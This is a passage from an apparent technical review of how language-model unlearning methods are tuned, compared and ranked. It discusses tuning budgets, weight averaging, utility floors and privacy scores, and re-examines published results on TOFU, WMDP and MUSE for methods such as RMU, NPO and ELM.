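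Whether a common base model is enough depends on the claim. One model is enough to show that a method can work. Choosing a method for a particular product requires testing only on the model that product uses. Claiming that method A is generally better than method B requires testing on at least two existing models from different families, with settings searched separately on each. Two sizes of Llama count as one family here because their results agreed so closely.

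Two models are still weak evidence when the margin is small. If A and B were equally good, chance would put one of them ahead on both models half the time, on all of three models a quarter of the time, and on all of six about 3% of the time. Fewer than six models are enough when the lead is well beyond the variation between random seeds, but a lead of a point or two may require all six.

A general claim also needs a planted version of one of the two existing models, which makes three starting points. Using the same model for both kinds of knowledge, with matched subjects as in GEMMU, keeps differences between models out of the comparison. The planted version also makes it possible to train a retain-only model. If the claim is only about deleting records that a company added by fine-tuning, planted models from two families are the right test, and the pre-trained target is unnecessary.

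Testing from several starting points is feasible for at least some methods. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) tests its method on both pre-trained knowledge and planted TOFU authors, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for each, which gives four starting points.

Researchers should report results for each model separately. In GEMMU, the figures for KL minimisation are 34.0 points on LLaVA and 0.6 on Qwen, so the average of about 17 is far from both.

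## How much tuning does each baseline need?

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and unlearning methods need very different rates. In Chew and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, gradient ascent worked best at a rate of 0.000001 and IDK at a rate 200 times higher. Running both at the same rate would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

Chew and colleagues compared RMU and KL minimisation on LLaVA at two learning rates. In each test, both methods had identical settings, and the score was the retain average minus the forget average. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL minimisation seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL minimisation won by a wide margin. Either test would have looked fair on its own, yet they lead to opposite conclusions. Five of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed use one configuration for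 every method.

A badly chosen learning rate can also make a working method look useless. When Chew and colleagues used IDK to make Qwen forget a set of fruits, only the highest of the four learning rates, 0.0002, produced forgetting. The other three left accuracy on fill-in-the-blank picture questions almost unchanged after eight passes over the data.

### What a longer search buys

Tuning each method separately avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how many settings the researcher tries. Suppose a method's scores across random settings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The table shows the expected best score after trying a given number of random settings.

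| Settings tried | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 69.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 71.2 |

If two methods both have this distribution, neither is better. But if developers try 50 settings for their own method and 10 for the baseline, their method will lead by about 3.5 points on average.

Real scores are rarely normal, so Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, estimate the expected best score from the runs a researcher has already done:

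expected best of n = sum over all scores v of v · [ P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ]

P(V ≤ v) is the share of runs that scored v or less. The chance that n random runs all score v or less is this share raised to the power n, so the bracket gives the chance that v is the best of the n scores. The formula assumes the researcher drew the settings independently and at random.

For example, suppose a new method scored 40, 50, 55, 60 and 70 with five random settings, while a baseline scored 58 and 62 with two. A paper that reports only the best runs would show the new method ahead by 70 to 62. For a budget of two runs each, the formula gives 60.6 for the new method and 61.0 for the baseline, which puts the baseline slightly ahead.

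Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased, and found that it tends to be too low. The formula can count the same run twice, which wastes part of the budget. Averaging the best score over all ten pairs of different runs removes the bias and gives the new method 62, the same as the baseline. Neither calculation can predict which method would score higher after 50 trials, because the baseline has had only two.

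Which of two methods performs better can depend on the number of tuning trials. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a neural network at classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network was better with more.

If two methods were tuned unequally and the one with less tuning wins, the result is still informative, because tuning the winner further wouldn't reverse it. If the one with more tuning wins, the cause could be the method or the extra tuning. Readers often can't tell which method was tuned more. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues checked, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tuning trials.

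### Why equal numbers of trials can still be unfair

Some methods have more settings to tune than others. Gradient difference has three main ones, the learning rate and the weights of its two loss terms. RMU also has the size c and the target layer, for a total of five. Trying three values of each setting takes 27 runs for gradient difference and 243 for RMU, so a budget of 27 trials per method would cover every combination for gradient difference but only a ninth of them for RMU.

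A trial of one method can also take longer than a trial of another. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed unlearning runs on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. NPO took 20.5 minutes and gradient difference took 10.5, probably because NPO also needs the original model's predictions. The two methods therefore couldn't get both the same number of trials and the same computing time. With equal time, NPO would get about half as many trials.

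The range of values tried matters as much as the number. In GEMMU, Chew and colleagues tried four learning rates for each of the eight methods that have one, on each of two models. In 11 of these 16 searches, the best rate was the highest they tried, so a still higher rate might have done better. KL minimisation on Qwen was one of the 11, which may explain its poor result there. In one other search, for gradient ascent on LLaVA, the best rate was the lowest they tried, which is unsurprising because that method did about as much harm as good at any strength.

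Chew and colleagues also tuned one setting at a time. They compared three values of RMU's c at a learning rate of 0.00001, then used the best one at 0.00005, their final learning rate. This took six runs instead of the twelve in a full grid, but the best c at one rate may not be the best at a rate five times higher.

### Three hundred trials per method

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, could run much longer searches because they worked with small image classifiers. They tested 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and network. Each method had to forget a random tenth of the training images, so they could retrain a model without those images for reference. For each method and combination, they ran three searches of 100 trials, then applied the best settings to ten models with different starting weights. The study involved more than 100,000 models.

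Cadet and colleagues sorted the methods into best, middle and worst groups by how closely each method's accuracy matched the retrained model's, and again by how well it resisted an attack meant to distinguish forgotten images from images the model never saw. Two entries from a 2023 competition did best overall. Masked Small Gradients (MSG) resets weights chosen by comparing the gradients on the retain and forget sets, then trains on the retain set. Convolution Transpose (CT) transposes the weight matrices in the network's convolutional layers, then trains on the retain set. For accuracy, MSG reached the best group in eight of nine combinations and CT in seven. For resistance to the attack, both reached it in all nine.

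According to Cadet and colleagues, most new methods had been compared only with fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent, and training on random labels. Fine-tuning was a strong baseline once they tuned it, and it equalled MSG on the accuracy measure. Gradient ascent never reached the best group on either measure, and for accuracy it was in the worst group in seven of nine combinations. Beating gradient ascent is therefore very weak evidence that a new method works well. They recommend replacing gradient ascent as a baseline with NG+, a close relative of gradient difference. NG+ reached the best group in five combinations on each measure.

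Gradient ascent failed even after a search of 300 trials, so the fault almost certainly lies in the method rather than in bad settings. After only three or four trials, either could explain a poor result.

Even 300 trials can select a run that looks poor on another measure. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, MSG reduced one network's test accuracy to 38%, compared with 55% for the retrained model and 54% for fine-tuning. The search gave resistance to the attack three times the weight of each accuracy gap, which may have favoured aggressive settings. The study provides little evidence about which method would best remove a subject from a language model, because the data to be removed were random photographs.

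### Starting from each paper's own settings

Such long searches take a lot of compute with language models. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) describes a procedure that takes less, and uses it to compare older methods with the paper's own, ATWU, which learns which words in each forget example to suppress. On TOFU, the procedure has two stages.

1. Run 50 trials for each method on a Llama model with one billion parameters, varying all the settings under search. The first trial uses the settings that the method's original paper recommends, and an optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the rest.
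2. Move the best settings to a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Try five learning rates there, at most five times higher or lower than the first-stage winner, and leave everything else unchanged.

The first stage starts with each baseline's published settings, so no baseline can finish it with a worse selection score than those settings would give. The second stage is needed because the best learning rate can change with model size. NPO's best rate was the same on both models, but the rate chosen for RMU rose about 4.5-fold, from 0.000049 to 0.00022.

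Careful tuning greatly improved RMU's standing. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues had placed it below several NPO-type methods. On the same benchmark, Yüce and colleagues gave RMU a score of 85.9, compared with 91.7 for ATWU, 62.8 for SimNPO and 43.0 for NPO. Their score is the percentage of target knowledge removed minus the percentage lost of the knowledge meant to be kept, so a perfect method scores 100. JensUn scored 88.3 but badly damaged the model's writing. Yüce and colleagues think RMU ranked lower in the earlier study mainly because it was poorly tuned, particularly in the choice of target layer, which can change its score a great deal by itself.

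RMU may perform better with a wider search. Its best learning rate was close to the upper limit in both stages, and its best target layer was the lowest one allowed. Each final score also comes from a single run, so the 5.8-point gap between RMU and ATWU is weak evidence that ATWU is better.

ATWU had an advantage because its developers set the weights of three extra terms in its training objective before the search began. The 50 trials don't include whatever work went into choosing those weights. In separate tests on the smaller model, ATWU removed at least 65% of the target knowledge with one of these terms and about 50% without it. People who invent a method nearly always know more about it than about its rivals, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully measure or correct for this. Comparisons by researchers with no method of their own to promote, such as Cadet and colleagues,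 avoid most of the problem.

### Averaging weights instead of repeating the search

Yang and colleagues propose averaging the weights of a few models in place of most tuning runs. They found that training loss is a poor measure of an unlearned model's quality, because the loss moved steadily in one direction during training while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. A developer therefore has to test finished models, which is much faster than training them. For NPO on the one-billion-parameter Llama model, a quick test took about three seconds.

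Their main procedure, EfficientSoup, trains two unlearned models with a method's recommended settings and different random seeds. It then mixes the weights of the original model, θ₀, with those of the better unlearned model, θ₁:

θ(mix) = (1 − t) · θ₀ + t · θ₁

A search similar to repeated halving finds a good value of t between 0 and 1. The procedure then mixes the result with the second unlearned model in the same way. It tests six to eight mixtures in all and requires no further training. Since a smaller t brings the model closer to its original state, the first step probably lets the developer adjust the strength of unlearning after training. That would help most when unlearning has changed the models too much.

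On TOFU, Yang and colleagues compared EfficientSoup with seven ordinary tuning runs. For NPO on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, EfficientSoup took 2.5 GPU-hours instead of 8.4 and raised a combined score for forgetting and retention from 6.62 to 6.82. For NPO on WMDP, it took 2.8 GPU-hours instead of 7.6, lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 28.6% to 27.4%, and raised MMLU accuracy from 50.1% to 51.2%. Across the benchmarks, tuning used 2.4 to 3.3 times as much compute as EfficientSoup.

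Nearly all of the saving comes from training two models instead of six or seven. The saving would be far larger compared with a 50-trial search, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether their mixtures could match the result of such a search. They also offer PerformanceSoup, a procedure for developers who have already done their tuning runs. It averages the finished models, giving better ones more weight and dropping any that make the average worse. On TOFU, this added at most about 1% to the compute used.

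Mixing weights can also change which method wins. After ordinary tuning on the one-billion-parameter model, SimNPO led gradient difference by 6.89 to 6.12. After mixing with EfficientSoup, gradient difference led by 7.36 to 7.10. The order also reversed on two of the other five models. But when a language model judged the quality of the answers, gradient difference scored 1.0 after mixing, compared with 6.1 for SimNPO, so few developers would prefer it. A researcher who mixes weights for one method should do so for all of them, and should label the results as variants, because the original training procedures would not have produced those models.

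### Which data may decide the best run?

Researchers normally choose settings on validation data and report results on separate test data. In unlearning, the forget set is both training data and the data to be removed, so it isn't clear whether researchers may also use it to tune settings.

If a deletion request covers exactly the records in the forget set, tuning on them is legitimate. A company that must delete 400 customer records has those records and can check every candidate model against them before release. It should still test reworded questions, since a model may no longer output a record when asked in the original words but still output it when asked in others.

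Concept erasure is different because the forget set is only a sample of the subject, so a run can do well on the sample and leave the rest of the subject intact. Researchers should choose the best run using other questions about the same subject and keep a third group of questions for the final test. GEMMU has only five training examples per concept, so Chew and colleagues chose both the settings and the stopping point on the training examples. This avoided tuning on the test examples, but it may have favoured runs that overfitted. In one case they report, forgetting and retention both looked better on the training examples than on the test examples. They recommend a separate validation set for benchmarks with more data.

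Using a retrained model to tune a method is also questionable. Cadet and colleagues chose settings that brought each method's accuracy close to that of a model retrained without the forget set. This is reasonable in a study of what the methods can achieve, but a company that had such a model would use it instead of unlearning. It is more realistic to tune on a different forget set of the same kind, small enough to make retraining practical, and fix the settings before the real request arrives.

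The metric used to select runs matters too. Yüce and colleagues used extraction strength on retained answers minus extraction strength on forgotten ones, because one pass of their full evaluation, in which a language model graded answers to reworded questions, cost about $180. Extraction strength requires an exact match to the end of an answer, so a model that gets only the last word wrong appears to have forgotten everything. On the smaller model, a method called FUNDIAL scored 0.712 on the selection metric and ATWU scored 0.717, but on the full evaluation they scored 35.4 and 78.1. A sensible compromise is to use the cheaper metric to pick a few candidates for each method, then choose among them with a fuller evaluation on validation questions.

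Part of the winning run's score may come from a lucky random seed. Researchers can check this by repeating the chosen settings with new seeds and reporting the average. The variation between repeats also helps them decide when a baseline has had enough tuning. If the best setting lies well inside the range searched and doubling the number of trials improves the score by less than this variation, further search is unlikely to change the comparison.

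## How should methods be ranked when forgetting costs utility?

Results tables usually show one point on each method's trade-off curve between forgetting and utility. Two such points show which method ranks higher only if one method both forgets more and keeps more utility. In an invented example, researchers run methods A and B at four strengths each and measure how much of the target knowledge each run removes.

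| Utility kept | Removed by A | Removed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 45% | 15% |
| 95% | 60% | 45% |
| 90% | 66% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 92% |

The curves cross between 95% and 90% utility. A is better for a developer who can give up at most 5% of the model's utility, and B is better for one who can give up 10%. If a paper reports only the first row for A and only the last row for B, readers can see that B forgets more and damages the model more, but they can't see that A forgets more at 95% utility.

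### Comparing methods at equal utility

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum utility and compare only forgetting among the checkpoints that meet it. In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) searched settings for every method, discarded checkpoints that kept less than 95% of the original model's utility, and reported each method's remaining checkpoint with the most forgetting. Their own method, ReGLU, initialises low-rank adapters in directions where activations vary a lot on forget text and little on retain text. On WMDP with Zephyr-7B, plain gradient difference lowered average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.6% to 47.7%. Adding ReGLU lowered it to 35.1%, and adding VILA, an older way of initialising the adapters, to 38.1%.

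A floor hides differences in utility above it. Xiao and colleagues report only forgetting scores, reasoning that utility was comparable. But if a model scores 60% on MMLU, a floor set at 95% of that score is 57%, and a model at the floor has lost nearly 9% of its above-chance accuracy. Another method may have lost none, and that difference would matter if the two methods' forgetting scores were only 3 points apart. The choice of floor can also change which method ranks first, as it does for A and B, so it's safer to report results at two or three floors.

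A floor can also produce a winner when no method has forgotten enough. On the TOFU task of removing 10 authors from Llama-2-7B, ReGLU had the best log forget quality of eight variants, at −5.4, but its model was still easy to tell apart from the retain-only model. The usual threshold for meaningful forgetting is a p-value of 0.05, which is −1.3 in base-ten logarithms and −3.0 in natural ones, so ReGLU missed it in either base.

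Researchers can avoid choosing a floor by drawing the whole curve. They vary each method's strength, plot forgetting against retention for every run, and look for a method that stays ahead along the whole range. *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) did this on MUSE's news articles and on RWKU. Its method lowers the target probability of the correct next word to 1/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size, and scales up the other words' probabilities so that the total remains 1. It recalculates this target from the current model throughout training.

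On the news articles, Unilogit had the best curve, and its scores changed smoothly with the learning rate. The curves for NPO and UNDIAL were irregular, so a small change in settings could make the result much worse. Plain gradient ascent did poorly elsewhere but came close to Unilogit on RWKU, because at gentle settings it doesn't yet badly damage the model. A table with only one heavily trained gradient ascent run would not show this.

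Curves take more compute, since every point is a training run, and they can cross, leaving no overall winner. They also depend on how thoroughly the researcher explored each method's settings. On RWKU, Vasilev and colleagues swept the learning rate for Unilogit and UNDIAL but took the other methods' settings from the original papers. RWKU also has no retain-only model, so they had to mark a plausible target region on the plot by judgement.

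It takes less compute to adjust finished models until their utility matches. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) blends the original and unlearned weights, as EfficientSoup does, but chooses the unlearned model's share, α, to equalise utility across methods.

1. Measure the original model's extraction strength on retained answers.
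2. Find the largest α at which the blend keeps a chosen share τ of that score. A larger α preserves more of the unlearning.
3. Compare the blends' extraction strength on the forgotten answers, where lower is better.

Before blending, gradient ascent forgot more than NPO but retained less, so neither was clearly better. After blending, Wang and colleagues judged NPO better overall. They prefer blending to retuning because it requires no further training and because scores changed smoothly with α but erratically with the training settings.

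The table gives their results for five methods on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. Each cell shows extraction strength on the forgotten answers, followed in brackets by the share of retained extraction strength, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | 10 authors removed | 20 authors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 (100%) | 0.83 (100%) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 (94%) | 0.49 (85%) |
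| Gradient difference | 0.34 (90%) | 0.10 (94%) |
| KL minimisation | 0.10 (87%) | 0.28 (94%) |
| NPO | 0.11 (87%) | 0.37 (94%) |
| RMU | 0.40 (86%) | 0.75 (95%) |

With 20 authors, gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO all kept 94% of the retained score, so their forgetting scores are directly comparable, and the oldest of the three has the best score by a wide margin. With 10 authors, retention is much less closely matched. NPO seems to forget far more than gradient ascent, but it kept 87% of the retained score while gradient ascent kept 94%. The difference in forgetting would probably be smaller at equal retention.

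Blending can weaken unlearning but can't strengthen it, so it can't correct a method whose settings were too gentle. It also covers only the straight line between two sets of weights. An early checkpoint from gradient ascent lies off that line and might beat every blend made from the ruined final model. Dorna and colleagues also object that the procedure measures both forgetting and utility by extraction strength alone. It therefore can't detect a model that has forgotten too much or that answers questions about the forgotten subject with gibberish.

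### One experiment, two opposite rankings

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the version of TOFU that removes 20 authors, using Llama 3.2 1B. They combined ten metrics into three scores, each a harmonic mean. The forgetting and utility scores are the ones described earlier for RMU on TOFU. The privacy score uses four membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to infer whether a text was in its training data. The score is high when the attacks give similar results on the unlearned model and the retain-only model.

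The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three. In a second ranking, Dorna and colleagues left out privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
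| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

IdkNLL simply trains the model to answer "I don't know". Gradient difference is last in the first ranking and first in the second, although the models are the same. With its privacy score of 0.00327 before rounding, the two calculations are:

with privacy: 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.00327 + 1/0.79) = 3 / 308 ≈ 0.01

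without privacy: 2 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79) = 2 / 2.30 ≈ 0.87

The privacy term contributes 306 of the 308 in the first denominator. A harmonic mean of three numbers cannot exceed three times the smallest, so gradient difference would have scored below 0.01 even with perfect forgetting and utility. With an arithmetic mean, SimNPO would still lead with 0.65, but gradient difference would come second with 0.59, ahead of AltPO at 0.55 and RMU at 0.53. The reversal therefore depends on the type of average as well as on the privacy score.

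The privacy score is so low because gradient difference forgets too much. The retain-only model has a forgetting score of 0.31, since a model can get parts of an answer right without having been trained on it. Gradient difference scores 0.97, which means its model gives the forgotten answers a far lower probability than a model never trained on them would. These unusually low probabilities can reveal which texts the developer tried to remove.

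The second ranking rewards this excess. Dorna and colleagues report an overall score of 0.58 for the retain-only model in both rankings, but the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores alone is 0.47, which would place it below six of the eight methods. Because the retain-only model represents perfect unlearning, a rule that ranks it this low is unsuitable for a task whose aim is to imitate it.

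The first ranking has its own problem, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility only. They left out privacy because a real developer would have no retain-only model to measure it with. The search therefore favoured strong forgetting, which the final score then penalised because it included privacy. Gradient difference might have scored much better with gentler settings. SimNPO's lead may also depend partly on which settings were in its grid. If one of them had produced much more forgetting at the same utility, the search would have picked it, and SimNPO's privacy score might have been lower.

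The tuning budgets were less equal than the stated 27 trials per method. The grids in the paper's appendix contain 27 combinations for NPO, IdkDPO, AltPO, RMU and UNDIAL, but 20 for gradient difference and IdkNLL. SimNPO's grid seems to have 24, though one symbol is listed twice, probably by mistake. These differences hardly matter, because if scores follow a normal distribution, going from 20 random trials to 27 raises the expected best score by only about 0.13 standard deviations.

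SimNPO leads RMU by 0.01, and the published table gives no variation between random seeds, so the two are effectively tied. When Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics, the four privacy attacks that separate SimNPO and RMU from most other methods were the least robust to further training and to rounding of the weights. In a later conference presentation, they called the ranking of methods "highly variable".

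### Which methods does each metric favour?

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 methods on the biology part of WMDP with Llama-3 8B Instruct and sorted them into three families. Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and two hardened versions of NPO push the model's outputs away from those of the original model. RMU and three related methods, including TAR, disrupt the model's activations. DPO, IDK+AP (which adds a term to preserve normal answers) and ELM steer the model towards refusals or ignorance.

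Fan and colleagues measured forgetting both by multiple-choice accuracy and by having a second model judge whether the model's written answer implied the correct one. They also split the utility tests into multiple-choice tests (MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA) and tests that require written answers (IFEval for following instructions and GSM8K for mathematics).

Multiple-choice accuracy can't distinguish between a model that picks the wrong option and one that can no longer answer. On a question about the risks of synthesising RNA viruses, both NPO and RMU changed the model's choice from the correct B to D. When asked to write out the answer, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate" and the RMU model wrote a grammatical but meaningless phrase. Across the test, NPO lowered the scores of all four answer letters to nearly the same value, whereas RMU mostly changed their order.

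The written test has its own bias. It counts gibberish as successful forgetting, because gibberish doesn't imply the correct answer, and this helps methods like NPO. The test also isn't entirely free-form, since the prompt includes two examples that show the model how to reply with one of the listed options.

Methods that train refusals do badly on multiple-choice forgetting. A model can learn to write "I don't know" and still give the correct letter the highest probability. But ELM, which is classed with them, reduced biology accuracy to 29.7%, close to chance, in its own developers' test. In the written test, the refusal methods' results varied more, and DPO did best among them. DPO also stayed close to the original model on IFEval and GSM8K, an advantage that MMLU did not show. The refusal methods also needed different training material, so GPT-4o turned the forget texts into questions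 and answers for them.

The ranking of the families depends on which scores are counted. On forgetting alone, the methods that push outputs away from the original generally did best. When Fan and colleagues averaged both kinds of forgetting and both kinds of utility, the RMU family came first, the refusal family second, and the NPO family last. RMU, DPO and SimNPO were the best methods in their families. Fan and several co-authors had helped develop SimNPO and both hardened versions of NPO, so this ranking did not favour their work.

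Most of these results appear only in plots, but Fan and colleagues give numbers for NPO and RMU at full precision and with weights rounded to four bits. The MUSE rows show word overlap with the correct answers to questions about the books.

| Test | NPO, full | NPO, 4-bit | RMU, full | RMU, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology accuracy (lower is better) | 28% | 28% | 27% | 26% |
| MMLU accuracy | 46% | 46% | 60% | 56% |
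| MUSE books, forgotten (lower is better) | 2.1 | 30.3 | 24.4 | 8.2 |
| MUSE books, retained | 55.3 | 48.8 | 59.6 | 25.8 |

On WMDP, NPO and RMU are practically tied at forgetting, but RMU keeps 14 more points on MMLU. This gap weakens Fan and colleagues' argument that the two methods have similar utility on multiple-choice tests and that only the written tests show the damage from NPO. The methods may look similar when the three multiple-choice tests are averaged, but they differ widely on MMLU alone.

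On the MUSE books, NPO forgets far more than RMU at full precision, but RMU forgets more when the weights are rounded to four bits. RMU's improvement is not a real success, because its score on retained material also falls by more than half. A utility floor applied after rounding would probably exclude RMU.

Metrics based on exact wording introduce another bias. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes models that scored near zero on TOFU's measures of answer probability, word overlap and truth ratio, although their answers still contained the sensitive facts in other words. NPO and its variants are prone to this because they lower the probability of one answer, and much of that probability moves to close paraphrases. The paper proposes having a language model judge the content of the answers.

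Ranking methods by closeness to a retain-only model favours those that stop unlearning at the right moment. The membership attacks in Dorna and colleagues' comparison measure the probability of the original text, not what the model writes instead. AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, roughly as a model that never saw the facts would, but it got the same privacy score as NPO, 0.06.

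### Choosing a rule for the purpose

Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, from unlearning a broader concept or ability. They place TOFU and MUSE's news articles close to untraining, WMDP under unlearning, and the MUSE books in between. The right ranking rule depends on where a task falls in this range.

For privacy deletion, the model should behave as if it had never seen the record. Researchers should therefore set a minimum utility and rank the methods that meet it by how closely they match a model trained only on the retained data, counting both too much and too little forgetting as errors. By this rule, SimNPO is a much better candidate than gradient difference, regardless of their forgetting scores. As with tuning, a company would have to apply this rule to a smaller practice set.

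In copyright cases, the rule depends on what the rights holder demands. If they want the model to stop reproducing a book, the natural score is how much of the text someone can extract at a fixed level of utility. The model may still know the plot, which it could have learned from reviews. If they want the book's influence removed, the privacy rule fits better. In both cases researchers should test the model at the precision the company will use, since NPO's score on the forgotten books rose from 2.1 to 30.3 after rounding.

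When the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, resemblance to a retain-only model matters little, and a developer may accept a model that is unusually bad at the subject. But accuracy well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions shouldn't improve a method's rank, because a model may need to identify the right answer to avoid it so consistently. The utility floor should cover neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary biology, as well as general knowledge.

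Methods that pass the floor should be ranked by how much knowledge returns under attack, and the attack should match how people will access the model. Anyone can retrain published weights, while users of a hosted chatbot are mostly limited to jailbreaks. In Fan and colleagues' tests, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted both retraining on the forget set and jailbreaks better than RMU did. But RMU held up better than NPO on multiple-choice questions after retraining on unrelated tasks. ELM had almost no resistance to jailbreaks, while IDK+AP's unlearning was barely weakened by them. Fan and colleagues suspect that NPO and similar methods resist jailbreaks partly because the models can no longer write coherent answers, so the utility floor needs to include written tasks too.

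## What does it mean when a method fails on a task its authors never tried?

On the WMDP biology questions with Zephyr-7B, RMU and ELM perform almost equally well. On the Harry Potter questions, which RMU's developers never tried, RMU removes far less than ELM. RMU may work only on the kind of subject its developers designed it for, or the people who applied it to Harry Potter may have set it up badly. Both results come from the paper that introduced ELM, which describes its baselines in enough detail to weigh the two explanations.

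The comparison on Harry Potter favours ELM because ELM's original paper tested it on that task and RMU's did not. Gandikota and colleagues used models released by the methods' developers for some baselines and trained their own ports for others. The table shows which baselines are ports and how many settings Gandikota and colleagues tried for each.

| Test | Base model | RMU | RepNoise | WHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
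| WMDP | Zephyr-7B | released weights | port, 18 settings, then 60 more | not run |
| WMDP | Mistral-7B | port, 18 settings | port, 60 settings | not run |
| WMDP | Llama-3-8B | port, 18 settings | port, 60 settings | not run |
| WMDP | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | port, settings from Llama-3-8B | port, settings from Llama-3-8B | not run |
| Harry Potter | Llama-2-7B Chat | port, 18 settings | not run | released weights |

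Each search for RMU covered 18 settings, combining two values of the retain weight α, three groups of layers and three learning rates. The searches for RepNoise show that failing at 18 settings is weak evidence that a method can't do a task. On Zephyr, none of the first 18 settings for RepNoise lowered WMDP accuracy much without destroying MMLU accuracy. Gandikota and colleagues then tried another 60 and found one that lowered biology accuracy to 29.7%. Without this second search, which they did not run for RMU, RepNoise would have looked incapable of the task.

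The next table gives accuracy on the biology questions, with MMLU accuracy in brackets.

| Base model | No unlearning | RMU | RepNoise | ELM | ELM's lead over RMU on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 (58.5) | 30.5 (57.5) | 29.7 (53.3) | 29.7 (56.6) | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 (59.7) | 33.5 (27.1) | 35.3 (55.0) | 28.7 (55.4) | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 (62.1) | 49.4 (40.1) | 54.7 (54.2) | 33.3 (57.2) | 16.1 |
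| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 (63.7) | 46.2 (56.5) | 59.9 (60.1) | 32.2 (61.6) | 14.0 |

On Zephyr, where the RMU scores come from the released model, ELM leads by 0.8 points on biology and RMU leads by 0.9 on MMLU. On the other three models, where RMU was ported, it trails ELM on both scores. The Mistral port loses most of its biology knowledge, but its MMLU accuracy of 27.1% is close to random guessing. Gandikota and colleagues say they chose the runs with the lowest WMDP accuracy that didn't "completely destroy" MMLU accuracy. Either their search produced no good run or they applied this rule loosely.

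In the Harry Potter test, RMU and ELM also trained on different copies of the novels' text. Gandikota and colleagues gave RMU another dataset because it did much worse on ELM's dataset. The change helped RMU, but nobody knows whether it would have helped ELM too. The best RMU run used the lowest learning rate, the lowest α and the latest group of layers in the search, so a wider search might well have found something better. MMLU accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.2% for RMU, 43.1% for WHP and 45.3% for ELM.

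### Two readings of the gap

The first reading is that ELM is the more general method. After unlearning with ELM, biology accuracy was between 28.7% and 33.7% on all six models that Gandikota and colleagues tried, the largest of which was Llama-3-70B, and MMLU accuracy never fell by more than 5 points. They chose ELM's strength, adapter size and layers on Zephyr and say they kept these settings for later experiments. If ELM works almost anywhere with one configuration, that is an advantage over a method that needs a careful search on each model, even if an expert could make the two perform equally well. They did give Llama-3-8B some extra attention, though, by varying the weights of ELM's three loss terms on that model.

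The second reading is that the RMU ports were poor. The Mistral-7B result is good evidence for this, because Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. It would be strange if RMU could remove biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B while lowering its MMLU score by only one point, but had to ruin Mistral-7B. Ataee and Triantafillou's much better RMU result on Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, also suggests that the ports were poor.

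Gandikota and colleagues caution about their RMU search on Harry Potter. That caution applies equally to the methods they ported to WMDP, for which they ran searches of the same size or none.

### Was the steering coefficient to blame?

One possible fault is the steering coefficient, the c in RMU's target c·u, which stayed at 6.5 in all the WMDP runs. The right value depends on the size of the activations. Suppose, for example, that activations on forget text have length 5 in model A and length 50 in model B, and that both start at right angles to u, as is roughly true of random directions in thousands of dimensions. Suppose also that c is 6.5 and training has moved each activation halfway to its target.

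| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining length in the old direction | 2.5 | 25 |
| Length in the direction u | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Angle turned | 52° | 7° |

Later layers rescale their input before using it, so its direction matters more than its length. These layers receive mostly noise in model A and almost the original signal in model B. Training would have to move model B's activation 91% of the way to the target to turn it by 52°, but only halfway if c were 65.

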